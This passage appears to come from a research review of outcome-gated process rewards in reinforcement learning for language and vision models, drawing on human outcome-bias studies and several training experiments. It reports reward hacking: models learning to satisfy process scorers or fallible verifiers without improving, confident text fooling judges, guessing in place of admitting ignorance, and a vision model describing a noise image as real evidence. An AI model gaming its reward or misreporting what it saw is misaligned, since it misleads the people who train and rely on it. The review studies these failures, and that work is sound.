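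This bias weakens the incentive to work without removing it, because effort also makes a win more likely. Each extra number raises the chance of winning by one sixth, which saves the agent another $0.11 on average. The full return on an extra number is therefore about $0.47 when the principal sees the roll and $0.57 when the roll is hidden. A number costs $0.50, so a purely selfish agent would lose slightly by buying one if the principal sees the roll and gain slightly if the roll is hidden. Outcome-only training also encourages sound reasoning indirectly, because sound reasoning makes success more likely.

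For each extra $1 of punishment, agents who had bought fewer than four numbers bought 0.12 more the next time. Agents who had already done their best by buying all four bought about 0.2 fewer the next time, although this estimate comes from only 51 agents. Luck by itself had no lasting effect on effort.

Brownback and Kuhn tried two remedies. First, they let principals choose not to see the roll before punishing, but about 90% looked when it was free and 30% when it cost $0.25. Second, they had outsiders with no stake in the game decide the punishment. Relative to how much they cared about effort, the outsiders were as biased as the principals. Other outsiders, paid for accuracy, guessed how many numbers an agent bought on average across all rounds. For the same visible effort, they guessed 0.16 numbers higher after a win than after a loss, so people apparently take luck as a sign of character.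 Hong and Henrich (2026), in *Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments*, likewise found that people attribute success and failure too strongly to skill or effort.

### Luck and reward outside the laboratory

Field researchers can't roll the die themselves, so they look for places where chance separates nearly identical performances.

*Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (Lefgren, Platt and Price, 2015) compared what professional basketball coaches did after narrow wins and narrow losses. A team that loses by one point is about as good as one that wins by one. According to Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*, which draws on more than 20,000 games, the two groups had nearly identical records in the five games before and after. Yet coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win.

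A second test used free throws, which defenders cannot block. An opponent's free-throw accuracy on a given night is almost entirely luck, and betting markets barely predict it. When the opponent made 80% of its free throws instead of 70%, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up for the next game. BYU's *Moral victories might spare you losing again* adds that such hasty changes tended to cause further losses. *Replication* (2023) found the same pattern in women's professional basketball, college basketball and American football, though it had weakened over time in some cases.

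The coaches resemble a learning algorithm more closely than the principals do, because a coach who misreads a result also changes his own behaviour. A policy gradient likewise moves a model away from whatever it did in a failed attempt, even one that nearly succeeded. But a coach makes a large change, such as benching a player, after one game, whereas a training run makes many small adjustments that can cancel out.

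In *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, Gauriot and Page (2019) studied football shots that hit the frame of the goal. Of these shots, 2,387 went in and 10,679 bounced away (*Skill vs luck*, The Conversation). Gauriot and Page matched scoring and non-scoring shots taken from within 45 centimetres of each other and found no visible difference in the players' skill or performance, but the scorers got much higher ratings from journalists and more playing time in the next match. The University of Technology Sydney (2019) reports that a lucky goal helped most when it was critical to the result and when the player was not yet established. The higher ratings are partly defensible because the goal did help the team, but the extra playing time is harder to justify because better later performance does not explain it.

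Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001) tested whether companies pay their chief executives for luck. They measured how pay responded to changes in company performance that came from events outside the executive's control, such as a change in the oil price for an oil company. Pay rose as much for a dollar gained through luck as for any other dollar. Better governed companies paid less for luck, which suggests that some executives had gained control of the process that set their pay, so paying for luck may not have been an error of judgment.

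People may also misjudge their own results. *Outcome bias in self-evaluations* (Meier, Flepp and colleagues, 2022) compared Swiss learner drivers who had narrowly passed the theory exam with those who had narrowly failed it. Months later, the narrow passers were significantly less likely to pass the practical exam. Examiners raised more objections to the on-the-spot decisions of drivers who had passed theory at the first attempt, which is consistent with worse preparation. The narrow passers may have concluded from a lucky pass that their preparation was good enough. A simpler explanation is that those who failed had to study again for a retake, and the extra study helped.

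### When people fail or expect to fail

The clearest response to failure in these experiments is to hide it. In one version of Brownback and Kuhn's game, the agent saw the roll and decided whether to show it to the principal, who then chose a punishment. Agents revealed 85% of wins and 46% of losses. When revealing cost $0.25, they still showed 64% of wins, and when it paid $0.25, they still hid 40% of losses. Showing a win lowered the punishment by about $0.44, while showing a loss had no clear effect. However, these agents were hiding bad luck rather than poor effort, since the principal always saw their effort.

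Outcome-based rewards can also encourage bad gambles. In *Outcome bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting*, Loewenfeld (2025) designed an experiment in which an agent picks one of two lotteries for a principal, who sees both results and decides on a bonus. Suppose lottery A pays $10, $1 and $2 in three equally likely states of the world, and lottery B pays $1, $2 and $3 in the same states. A is better because its prizes are $1, $2 and $10, compared with $1, $2 and $3 for B. But B pays more than A in two of the three states, so an agent who gets a bonus for beating the alternative should choose B. Loewenfeld's model predicts that biased principals will create this incentive unintentionally.

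The trap matters less when a result is simply right or wrong, because the approach most likely to earn the reward is also most likely to be right. It could matter when a judge compares two outputs and records only which one won.

People who must answer for a project's result may put more into it once it is going badly. Chang and colleagues cite a 1992 experiment by Simonson and Staw as evidence that outcome accountability increases commitment to sunk costs, meaning money or effort already spent. Under process accountability, people can defend a failure by saying they followed standard practice, which makes conformity a safe choice even if the practice no longer works.

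People who are accountable only for results may also learn less from near misses. In Tetlock's work on close calls, participants who were accountable for their process put less into investments that had nearly failed, and more into ones that had nearly succeeded, than participants who were accountable only for results. Gating process rewards on success also removes the distinction between close calls and clear outcomes.

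There is less evidence on carelessness. Brownback and Kuhn's agents reduced their effort after being punished for maximum effort, but they were reacting to a past punishment, and their chance of success in the next round had not fallen. None of these experiments compared how carefully people worked on tasks they expected to fail and on tasks they expected to pass.

### How far the parallel with a model goes

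Much of this human behaviour depends on what people expect others to think. When Brownback and Kuhn asked agents why they had hidden the roll, 58% said they expected bad luck to increase the punishment. Coaches' jobs and footballers' reputations also depend on how others judge them. A model may learn similar behaviour without any such fear, but training reinforces it only if attempts that contain it receive more reward than others. With a reliable answer key, hiding a failure brings no reward because the answer is still marked wrong. Hiding a failure could be rewarded if a judge model decides whether a proof is correct and a confident tone can fool it. Guessing is rewarded even with a perfect key whenever the guess is right.

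Models also get far more practice than people do. An agent in the die game played 13 rounds. To learn from wins and losses alone that one extra number helps, an agent would need about 70 rounds with the extra number and 70 without it, enough for a difference of two standard errors. A training run with 16 attempts per question, as DeepSeek-R1's had, produces more than 140 attempts from nine questions. Luck that misleads a person for a whole career could therefore average out within minutes of training.

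The advantage is smaller on hard problems. If a careful habit raises the chance of success from 2% to 3%, the same test needs almost 2,000 attempts with the habit and as many without it, and the effects of many habits have to be separated in a single run. Practice also doesn't help with anything the reward leaves out, such as the process scores that a gate discards.

The human evidence best supports the prediction that reasoning moves toward whatever the scorer rates highly. Forecasters with a process score wrote more persuasive explanations, but their forecasts were no better. They earned that score whether or not they were right, so the effect does not depend on gating the score on outcomes. The agents who hid their losses give some support to the prediction that admissions of failure become rarer, but they withheld a result, whereas the prediction is about a model that guesses when it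 should say it doesn't know.

The tournament was a poor test of whether decorative steps become more common. Forecasters knew roughly how the process score worked but not exactly which behaviours counted, so they could not easily add more of those behaviours to raise their scores. None of the researchers in these studies tested whether reasoning drifts on problems people cannot solve, or whether careful habits carry over from successes to failures. They measured accuracy, effort and pay, but did not grade the reasoning behind right and wrong answers separately. In a direct test, researchers would pay people for good reasoning only when their answer is right, include some problems they can't solve, and have blind raters grade the reasoning on both the solvable and the unsolvable problems.

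## Training experiments with and without the gate in mathematics and code

In 2025 and 2026, several teams trained two copies of a model that differed only in whether process scores counted after a failure, mostly to justify a gate they had already chosen. The gated copy was usually more accurate, but the gaps were small, and nearly all the teams measured only how many answers were right.

### Programming with three versions of the reward

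Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter programming model, for 500 steps with each of three rewards. The first used their hard gate, which counts the process score only if the program passes every test. The second used a soft gate, which multiplies the process score by the share of tests passed. The third added the process score without a gate. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems, the hard gate did best and the ungated reward did worst.

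Under addition, the average process score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 steps, while the model's programming stagnated. Under the hard gate, the score rose slowly and stayed moderate. The rapid rise under addition is the clearest evidence of scorer hacking in the ReCode experiments, because the model learned to write text that scored highly well before it wrote better programs. In an example from *VeriGate*, a model trained on process scores alone wrote a tidy step-by-step solution that scored highly, although it contained a basic error and reached the wrong answer.

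A process score near 1.0 for every attempt should do little harm by itself, since GRPO only compares attempts within a group. The damage probably comes from groups in which every program fails, because the scorer alone then determines the update.

The longer runs, of 1,600 steps, compare the gated reward with outcome-only training but not with addition. Averaged over nine test sets, the original model scored 50.4%, the outcome-only model 54.9% and the gated model 58.5%. The average gives every test set equal weight, and some of them are small. The LiveCodeBench percentages match a set of 41 easy, 53 medium and 72 hard problems, which gives these counts:

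| LiveCodeBench problems | Solved, outcome-only | Solved, gated | Average tokens, outcome-only | Average tokens, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (41) | 24 | 28 | 427 | 324 |
| Medium (53) | 8 | 11 | 568 | 442 |
| Hard (72) | 7 | 7 | 814 | 620 |

The gated model leads by 3.6 points overall, and the four extra easy problems account for 1.1 of those points. The gated process score made no difference to accuracy on the hard problems, as expected if it rarely affects groups with few successes.

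The scorer, trained on programming problems, also helped in mathematics. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 900 steps, and it averaged 51.5% across three tests when trained with the gated reward and 48.0% when trained without process scores. The two models tied on MATH500. On the 2024 AIME, the model trained with the gated reward solved 10 of the 30 problems, and the other solved 8.

The choice of scorer still matters when its reward is gated. When Fan and colleagues applied the same gate to a general-purpose reward model, the programming results were worse than with their own scorer. They also combined the gated reward with one that distinguishes between kinds of failure: −0.3 for a program that fails a test, −0.6 for one that crashes and −1 for one that doesn't compile. After 400 steps, the model trained on the combination solved 45 of the 166 LiveCodeBench problems, compared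 with 42 for the model trained on the gated reward alone. This three-problem difference is weak evidence that failed attempts contain information worth using.

### Three problems out of 46

Tu and colleagues made a similar comparison in mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with solutions to easier sub-questions as hints, then tested it without hints. Accuracy was 45.65% with a hard gate, 41.30% with a soft gate that allowed some reward for wrong answers, and 39.13% with a plain weighted sum.

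The test set has 46 problems, so these percentages correspond to 21, 19 and 18 problems solved. The hard gate leads one alternative by two problems and the other by three. Three hard-gated runs that differed only in their random seed solved 20, 21 and 22. For a gap of 15.2 points between two other training conditions, the paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 4.3 to 26.1 points. An interval of similar width around the three-problem lead, which is 6.5 points, would include zero.

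Tu and colleagues also tried nine combinations of the two constants in the hard-gated reward, the base reward for a correct answer and the mark that earns the full bonus. The best combination gave the 45.65% in the comparison above. The other eight scored between 39.4% and 42.8%, about the same as the soft gate and the plain sum. Changing a constant therefore lowered accuracy about as much as removing the gate did, which seems to be evidence against the gate, although Tu and colleagues interpret the results as support for it.

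The group size may also have favoured the gate. Tu and colleagues sampled only two attempts per problem, and in a group of two, GRPO gives the better-rewarded attempt an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however small the difference in reward. If each attempt succeeds 30% of the time, both fail in 49% of pairs, and under the plain sum the judge's marks alone determine those updates. With groups of eight, all the attempts would fail in only 6% of groups. An ungated reward might therefore do less damage with a more usual group size.

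The paper's other argument for the gate uses a "reward-hacking rate", the share of wrong answers with a process score of 3 or more. This rate was 34.2% without a gate, 18.7% with the soft gate and 0.0% with the hard gate. But it does not distinguish hacking from careful but failed attempts, since it counts both fluent nonsense and a proof that is sound until its last step. The judge's instructions also cap the score of a wrong answer at 3, so the rate is the share of wrong answers that got the highest score available to them.

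The 0.0% is probably not a measurement at all. A gate changes what a mark is worth to the model in training, and nothing in the rule stops the judge from giving a wrong answer a 3. The paper's own averages also contradict the figure, if they describe the same answers. Marks are whole numbers from 1 to 5. If no wrong answer had scored 3 or more, the average process score could be no higher than

$$0.4565 \times 5 + 0.5435 \times 2 = 3.37$$

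but the paper reports 3.89. Even with a 3 for every wrong answer, the average could only reach 3.91, so a true average of 3.89 would mean that nearly all the wrong answers got the top mark allowed. The 0.0% makes more sense as a restatement of the rule that wrong answers earn no process reward.

### When the outcome check can be fooled

All of this depends on the gate opening only for correct answers. Tu and colleagues used a judge model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to decide which answers were correct in both training and testing. Two of the researchers checked 20 randomly chosen verdicts without seeing the judge's scores and agreed with 19. Other judge models were somewhat stricter. When DeepSeek-R1 regraded the answers of another of the team's models, the number marked correct fell from 16 to 13, a change as large as the difference between the hard gate and no gate.

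Training can quickly make such errors more common. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) used GRPO with an outcome check that accepted some wrong answers. Over a run of 320 sampled responses, the share of test answers that the check accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The same happened with all five random seeds. By the end of the run, a gate that relied on this check would have opened for almost every wrong answer, leaving the process score as open to exploitation as under an additive reward.

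Programming tests are harder to fool than a judge, but they can still miss errors. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, the outcome-only model wrote a program to recognise perfect squares without accounting for negative numbers. The program passed the basic tests and failed only on a stricter set.

### Smaller benefits and other remedies

In mathematics, *From Outcomes to Strategies* (2026) used a learned scorer that rates solution strategies. Without the gate, accuracy peaked in the second pass through the training data and fell in the third, a late decline that the gated version avoided. The gate improved accuracy by only about one percentage point on average, and removing a step that normalises the scores within each group lowered it by about as much. Stopping the ungated run after the second pass would have avoided some of the loss.

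The gate helped most on the hardest problems in that experiment, but in Fan and colleagues' long training run the gated model had no lead on hard problems. The results are compatible because the comparisons differ. When most attempts at a problem fail, the gate removes much of the influence an additive scorer would have, but gated process scores add almost nothing to outcome-only training.

*From Outcomes to Strategies* also tested GRPO with an ordinary process reward model. This version scored 82.34% on MATH500, compared with 82.32% for GRPO with only correctness and format rewards. On a smaller competition set, the scores were 82.0% and 80.5%, respectively. Training took 318 hours of GPU time instead of 168. A developer with that reward model could reasonably have left out process scores.

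Verma's *What Broke & Why* gives a more practical account, about the search agent whose training score rose while its accuracy fell. Verma first suspected the limit on answer length, but the collapse came back after Verma doubled it. Multiplying the search terms in the reward by a gate stopped the hacking.

Verma concludes from further runs that the gate improves the quality of training but isn't needed to prevent collapse. A version with the plain sum, apparently trained with a separate method for keeping the model's outputs varied, did not collapse, though its results were worse and declined over time. A version rewarded only for its answers collapsed into making needless tool calls at around step 600. Among the versions with search terms in the reward, the worst had a gate that stayed the same size regardless of correctness.

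The size of the improvement is uncertain because two evaluations of Verma's best model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave scores of 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma does not resolve the difference, so the ranking of the versions is better supported than any particular score.

Verma also warns that a gate gives no signal if almost every attempt fails. Even the smooth gate passes only about 5% of the value of the search terms at an F1 of 0.1. For tasks this hard, Verma recommends first training the model on worked examples, giving partial credit for answers or starting with easier problems.

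A developer can also protect accuracy by phasing out the process score. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) did this with an agent that edits video. When the process reward had a constant weight, the agent's process score kept rising after the 30th update while its results got worse. It kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before producing a finished edit. When the researchers reduced the weight to zero between the 20th and 30th updates, the average result on three types of task was 0.568, about the same as the 0.559 from outcome-only training. The agent had some process guidance early on, including for failed attempts, but the process score no longer influenced training when reward hacking would have set in.

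Other developers have adopted a gate without testing what it contributes. Li and colleagues call their gate essential to interpreting their reward, but their experiments remove only two kinds of extra training data and leave it in place.

### Rewarding brevity only in right answers

A gate can also matter when the reward it controls is based on a simple count, which fluent text cannot distort. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for short answers. For each problem, they gave the shortest correct answer the largest bonus. In one run, they extended the bonus to wrong answers. The table gives averages over five mathematics tests.

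| Answers that earn the brevity bonus | Weight on brevity | Weight on correctness | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.9 | 62.4% | 3,974 |
| Correct only | 1.0 | 0.9 | 63.3% | 2,710 |
| Correct only | 0.9 | 1.0 | 61.8% | 3,243 |
| Correct only | 1.0 | 1.5 | 62.4% | 4,547 |
| Correct only | 1.5 | 1.0 | 60.3% | 4,482 |
| All | 1.0 | 0.9 | 60.2% | 4,658 |

With the weights that Han and colleagues chose, giving the bonus only to correct answers improved accuracy and made answers much shorter. But the ungated reward in this test was unusually bad. By the paper's formula, the bonus runs from 0.05 for the longest answer to 1.19 for the shortest. The longest correct answer therefore earned 0.95, leaving aside the reward for format. If wrong answers received the bonus on the same scale, the shortest of them earned 1.19, more than the longest correct answer. With a smaller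 bonus, an additive reward would have scored every correct answer higher than every wrong one.

It is also strange that a bonus for brevity made answers longer than no bonus did. Han and colleagues explain that rewarding short wrong answers weakens the pressure to keep right answers short. That would explain why a bonus had little effect, but not why it made answers longer. Two of the gated runs, which used other weights, had the same problem and produced answers of about 4,500 tokens, nearly as long as those of the ungated run. As in Tu and colleagues' experiment, the choice of constants mattered about as much as the gate.

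### Reasoning in the attempts that failed

The comparisons are fair evidence that a gate protects accuracy, compared with adding a fallible scorer's scores at a fixed weight. But accuracy doesn't measure whether failed attempts became more or less careful. Fan and colleagues' example of a program with a sound plan but a missing import counts as a failure, just like a program with no sensible plan.

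Fan and colleagues estimated how common such cases are before any gated training. They had a 32-billion-parameter model write 44,000 programs with reasoning, then used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the reasoning was flawless and whether the program followed it. They dropped the programs that didn't follow their reasoning, which left 33,146.

| Reasoning, according to the judge | Passed | Failed | Pass rate |
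|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 3,133 | 8,376 | 27% |
| Flawed | 5,051 | 16,586 | 23% |

By this count, a third of the failed programs had flawless reasoning, and a gate would have given them no process reward. The link between reasoning and success is weak, though statistically significant in a sample this large.

But the judge may have been too generous. A program that faithfully carries out a flawless plan should normally pass its tests, and 73% of these failed. Two people who checked 100 of the verdicts agreed with 91, which suggests a moderate error rate, though they may have missed the same subtle bugs as the judge. The gate withholds credit from thousands of careful attempts that failed if the judge was mostly right, but if it was often wrong, an additive reward based on its verdicts would give credit for thousands of hidden mistakes, as the developers fear. The table doesn't show which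 is true, because nobody established why those 8,376 programs failed.

None of the comparisons separately measured the soundness of failed attempts after training. Tu and colleagues report process scores averaged over right and wrong answers. Fan and colleagues compare two pieces of reasoning about the perfect-square problem, one scoring 0.22 after gated training and the other 0.06 after outcome-only training, but they offer this only as an illustration.

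Answer lengths give some indirect evidence. On the hard LiveCodeBench problems, Fan and colleagues' gated model wrote 620 tokens on average and the outcome-only model wrote 814. Each model failed on 65 of the 72 problems. If the gated model's failed attempts had averaged 814 tokens, its overall average would have been at least 735. Its failed attempts must therefore have been shorter than the outcome-only model's, unless the outcome-only model's seven successes were extraordinarily long.

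The brevity experiment supports the same conclusion. On the 2024 AIME, the model with the gated bonus averaged 6,641 tokens per answer and got 68% of its answers wrong. The model with no bonus averaged 9,822 tokens. The gated model's wrong answers must have averaged fewer than 9,822 tokens, because at that length they alone would have contributed 6,679 tokens to the average, more than the 6,641 it actually was.

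Han and colleagues gave the conciseness bonus only to correct answers. Fan and colleagues' scorer had learned to prefer reasoning without redundant steps, but its score counted only when the program passed. Conciseness appeared in failed attempts anyway. This supports the rival prediction that what a model learns from its successes carries over to attempts that fail, at least for a habit as general as brevity. It doesn't show that soundness carries over too, since a failed attempt may be shorter because it contains less padding or because the model skipped a check that would have caught the error.

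## Training experiments and causal tests with tool-using vision models

Some vision models can crop, enlarge or rotate an image before answering a question about it. The model receives the edited image as further input and can then answer or call the tool again. These steps make part of the process easy to check. A program can record whether a tool call ran without an error, and a person or a judge model can check whether the crop shows the object in the question. Both checks work just as well when the final answer is wrong.

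Most of the experiments start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model from Alibaba. Researchers usually test the trained models on V\*, a set of 191 multiple-choice questions about small objects in large photographs, and on HR-Bench, which has 800 questions at 4K resolution and 800 at 8K.

### The same tool reward with and without a gate

The most direct test of what a gate does to process comes from Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FaithEyes*. Their model edits images by writing short Python programs. A second copy of the model sees the question and the edited image, but not the first copy's reasoning, and decides whether the image helps. The tool reward is the share of calls that both ran and helped:

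$$r_{\text{tool}} = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{fail}} + n_{\text{unhelpful}}}{n_{\text{tool}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{tool}}$ is the number of calls in an attempt, $n_{\text{fail}}$ the number that crashed or returned nothing, and $n_{\text{unhelpful}}$ the number that ran but did not help. The reward has a weight of 0.2, compared with 1 for a correct answer. An attempt with one crash and one helpful crop therefore earns an extra 0.1.

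Wang, Xing and colleagues trained one version of the model with this reward added to every attempt and another that received it only when the answer was correct. With the additive reward, the failure rate of tool calls stayed low, and the model settled at about one call per question. With the gated reward, the failure rate spiked twice, reaching about 18%, and the number of calls then fell almost to zero and never recovered.

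Their explanation is close to the second of the four predictions, that process may drift on problems the model can't solve. On a question the model always gets wrong, working code gets no more reward than broken code, so nothing in the reward keeps the code working. The additive reward, by contrast, gives credit for a working, helpful call on every question.

The gated reward still favoured working code in successful attempts, and the same weights produce the code in both successful and failed attempts. If good habits carried over reliably from successes to failures, the reward should have kept the failure rate down in both. Brevity seems to have carried over in the text experiments, but working code apparently did not, or not enough.

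This evidence is weaker than it looks because it consists of training curves from one setup, and Wang, Xing and colleagues report no accuracy for the gated run. The failure rate also pools all the questions, so we can't tell whether the broken code came from questions the model couldn't answer. They sampled 12 attempts per question, so counting failures separately for questions with 12 wrong answers would test their explanation. The rate is also a share of the calls made, so it becomes noisier as calls become rare.

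The explanation also accounts for the broken code better than for the disappearance of tool use. A simpler possible explanation for the disappearance is that the gated bonus was too small. Suppose the model answers a question correctly half the time without a tool, and half its calls run and help. Under the additive reward, a call then earns an average bonus of 0.1, so calling increases the average total reward unless it lowers the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. Under the gated reward, the model gets the same bonus only when its answer is correct, so the threshold falls to about 4.5 points. A gated run with a larger bonus weight would show how much of the collapse in tool use came from the size of the bonus rather than from the gate itself.

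### A gated bonus that kept the model zooming

Zheng and colleagues also gated the tool reward for their model, DeepEyes, which earned a fixed bonus for a correct answer with at least one zoom. DeepEyes kept using its tool. During training it first zoomed more and more often, then became more selective. When Wang, Xing and colleagues tested the finished model, it averaged 1.0 calls per question on V\* and both versions of HR-Bench.

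For comparison, Zheng and colleagues also trained one version with no bonus and one with a bonus for zooming whether or not the answer was correct.

| Bonus for zooming | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 53.4% | 55.4% |
| Any answer | 87.4% | 72.1% | 71.8% |
| Correct answers only | 90.1% | 75.1% | 72.6% |

Without a bonus, the model soon stopped zooming. With the ungated bonus, it kept zooming a little but did not increase. When the bonus depended on a correct outcome, zooming gradually increased. Zheng and colleagues conclude that rewarding an action is not enough unless the reward also depends on a correct outcome.

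The accuracy figures support this only modestly. The gated version answered five more questions correctly than the ungated one on V\*, 24 more on HR-Bench 4K and about six more on HR-Bench 8K. The version without a bonus did far worse on HR-Bench, but it also scored lower there than the original model did before any training (68.8% on 4K and 65.3% on 8K). Another model that Zheng and colleagues trained on the same data to reason in text alone scored 75.4% on HR-Bench 4K, slightly more than DeepEyes. The 53.4% scored by the version without a bonus therefore looks more like the result of a training run that went wrong than an effect of not zooming.

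There is also no obvious reason for the gate to have increased zooming once zooming was common. Suppose every attempt in a group includes a zoom and the bonus is 0.5. Without the gate, correct attempts score 1.5 and wrong ones score 0.5. With the gate, the scores are 1.5 and 0. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so the advantages are identical. Neither reward adds anything for a second zoom, either. The difference between the two runs must have arisen while some attempts still skipped the tool, or by chance.

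### Why one gate kept tool use going and the other did not

DeepEyes earns its bonus with any zoom, even a pointless one, while the FaithEyes reward gives no bonus for a crop that the judge considers unhelpful. A model trained with the FaithEyes reward therefore has less incentive to call the tool on easy questions, where a crop rarely adds much.

The tools also differ in how easily they fail. DeepEyes only has to specify the corners of a rectangle, while the FaithEyes model has to write a program that runs. A model that often writes broken code loses part of its bonus and may also get the answer wrong, which strengthens the incentive to answer directly.

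The choice of training questions may matter as well. Zheng and colleagues removed questions that the original model always or never answered correctly. From the data on fine visual detail, they kept only questions that the model could solve when given a crop of the right region. The model could therefore earn a gated bonus on most questions from the start, and zooming was often useful. Wang, Xing and colleagues removed only the questions that their model answered correctly eight times out of eight, so any that it never solved stayed in. Part of their data came from the DeepEyes set, however, so the contrast is only partial. The filter's effect remains a guess, because nobody has varied it while holding the reward fixed.

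Tool use can also collapse with no tool reward, as it did in the DeepEyes version without a bonus. Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, found the same collapse in a model that had already learned to zoom. They trained Mini-o3, a model built for long visual searches, on 1,200 questions about how objects are arranged in three dimensions, and rewarded only correct answers. Early in training, about 20% of attempts used the tool. By step 80, only about 2% did, although accuracy had risen to 59.2%.

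Attempts that use the zoom are longer, so versions of GRPO that favour short attempts may discourage it. Kim and colleagues used a version meant to remove that preference and did not count attempts that ran out of turns as failures, but tool use collapsed anyway. When they added a gated bonus modelled on the one in DeepEyes, the model kept using the tool, but its accuracy improved only marginally.

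The FaithEyes comparison has no run without a tool reward, so it can't show whether the gate caused the collapse or failed to prevent one that would have happened anyway. Either way, the additive reward preserved a skill that the gated reward, at that weight, did not.

Whether the skill was worth preserving depends on the task. Kim and colleagues also trained a model that could never use the tool, and it scored 58.1%, about one point below the model that stopped zooming without being made to. They suggest that early zooming helps the model learn things that it can later do without the tool. Their best result came from adding a term that encouraged varied attempts, and tool use declined in that run too, so a fall in tool calls does not always mean that the model has become less careful.

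### What happens when the crops are random

A tool call that runs and shows the right object may still have no effect on the answer. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this by running DeepEyes on V\* normally, with the tool removed, and with every requested crop replaced by a crop of the same shape from a random part of the image. Accuracy was 83.3% both with and without the tool, and 83.8% with random crops, a difference of one question. Replacing the crops with random coloured noise also gave 83.8%.

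(These scores are lower than the 90.1% that Zheng and colleagues published. Wang, Xing and colleagues measured 84.3%, so the gap probably comes from how each team ran the test.)

In one example, DeepEyes was asked what a glove was made of. Before zooming, it wrote that rubber was common for gloves used with food and that it would zoom in to confirm. The tool returned noise, but the model described a smooth, pliable texture and answered "rubber" without mentioning that anything was wrong with the picture.

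Equal accuracy could hide crops that help on some questions and hurt on others, so Wang, Peng and colleagues also measured the effect of each call. They stopped the model just after it had received a crop and read off the probability that it gave to each answer option. Let $g$ be the probability of the correct option minus that of the most likely wrong one. The measure, which they call Visual Evidence Gain, compares $g$ after the real crop with $g$ after a random crop, with the preceding text held fixed:

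$$\text{VEG} = g_{\text{real}} - g_{\text{random}}$$

If the model favours the correct option by 0.70 after the real crop and by 0.60 after a random one, the gain is 0.10. Each measurement averages over three random crops.

For DeepEyes, 81% of calls had a gain between −0.01 and 0.01, and only 13% had an effect larger than 0.1 in either direction. This is partly because the model was often nearly certain before it zoomed, which left little room for a crop to help. But even among the 98 calls where it was less certain, 73.5% had almost no effect. The model's preference for the correct option rose by an average of 0.41 after a call. It rose by 0.36 with a random crop, so most of the apparent benefit did not depend on what the crop showed.

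DeepEyes scored just as well with no tool at all, and most of its zooms on V\* did not help it answer. Unchanged accuracy with random crops would not show this by itself, because a model that normally uses its crops can still go back to the original image when a crop is unhelpful.

The same tests on other models show how far the gate is to blame.

| Model | Bonus for using the tool | Calls per question | With tool | Without tool | Random crops |
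|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | Correct answers only | 1.0 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Pixel Reasoner | Not gated | 0.9 | 84.8% | 81.2% | 82.7% |
| Thyme | None | 0.1 | 83.2% | 80.2% | 82.2% |
| Mini-o3 | None | 2.1 | 87.8% | 82.3% | 23.6% |

Thyme, which edits images with code, had no tool bonus in training, yet random crops affected it almost as little as they affected DeepEyes. A gated bonus therefore can't be the only reason a model doesn't use its crops. Thyme is weak evidence for this, though, because it called its tool only about once in ten questions in this test, which left few crops to randomize. Wang, Xing and colleagues, however, counted 1.0 calls per question for the same model.

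Pixel Reasoner is a better comparison. Its bonus depends on how rarely the model uses the tool on a question, regardless of whether the answer is correct. The model called the tool on most questions. With random crops, it lost only about two points on V\* but 15 points on the MME-RealWorld-Lite benchmark, where DeepEyes lost 0.1, so its crops sometimes mattered.

Mini-o3 depended heavily on what its crops showed. Its accuracy fell to 23.6%, partly because it kept requesting crops until it ran out of calls. When forced to answer at that point, it scored 36.6%, still far below its normal accuracy. So training without a tool bonus can produce a model that relies on its crops, at least when the task requires a long search.

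Wang, Peng and colleagues suspect that training on outcomes causes decorative calls, because an attempt that uses its crop and one that ignores it earn the same reward if both are correct. They call this a hypothesis and note that a proper test would change only the reward. But on average, a policy gradient gives no outcome credit to a step that doesn't change the chance of success, so equal rewards alone don't explain why useless zooms persist.

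In DeepEyes, the bonus for zooming is the obvious candidate for the cause of decorative zooms. Without the bonus, the model stopped zooming. With the bonus gated on a correct answer, it zoomed about once per question, and most zooms had no effect on the answer, so the gate did not prevent decorative steps. This is good evidence for the prediction that such steps spread where success doesn't depend on them. But an ungated bonus also kept some zooming going, so the cause seems to be rewarding the model simply for making a call.

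### Paying for a call and paying for a useful one

If the problem is what the scorer checks, a better scorer should reduce decoration even without a gate. Wang, Xing and colleagues found evidence of this by taking the correct answers for which the model had edited the image and having a much larger model judge whether any of the edited images was helpful. When the tool reward depended on helpfulness, 53.1% of these answers on HR-Bench 8K had a helpful image. When it didn't, only 9.8% did. Average accuracy on the perception tests fell only from 79.4% to 78.1%, so a team that tracked accuracy alone would hardly have noticed that far fewer answers had a helpful image.

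Other models also commonly make irrelevant crops. *FaithEyes* cites a finding from CodeV, a 2026 project by Hou and colleagues, that models cropped the region the question asked about at least once in only about half of the questions they answered correctly. The CodeV model learned from a judge that scored every tool output, but it still had a lower share of helpful images than the FaithEyes model on all three perception benchmarks.

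When Wang, Xing and colleagues raised the weight of an additive reward for useful crops from 0.2 to as much as 0.8, accuracy fell, most sharply on reasoning problems. They think the model had begun to sacrifice correct answers to make tool calls that the judge would score highly. Developers gate process rewards on successful outcomes to prevent this behaviour.

Dong and colleagues compared several rewards on 11 tests of documents, photographs and charts. The averages below weight each test equally, although three use a partial-credit score instead of accuracy.

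| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers only | 64.3 |
| With a gated bonus for any tool call | 63.4 |
| With an ungated reward for accurate tool use | 62.3 |
| Accurate tool use first, then correct answers only | 67.8 |

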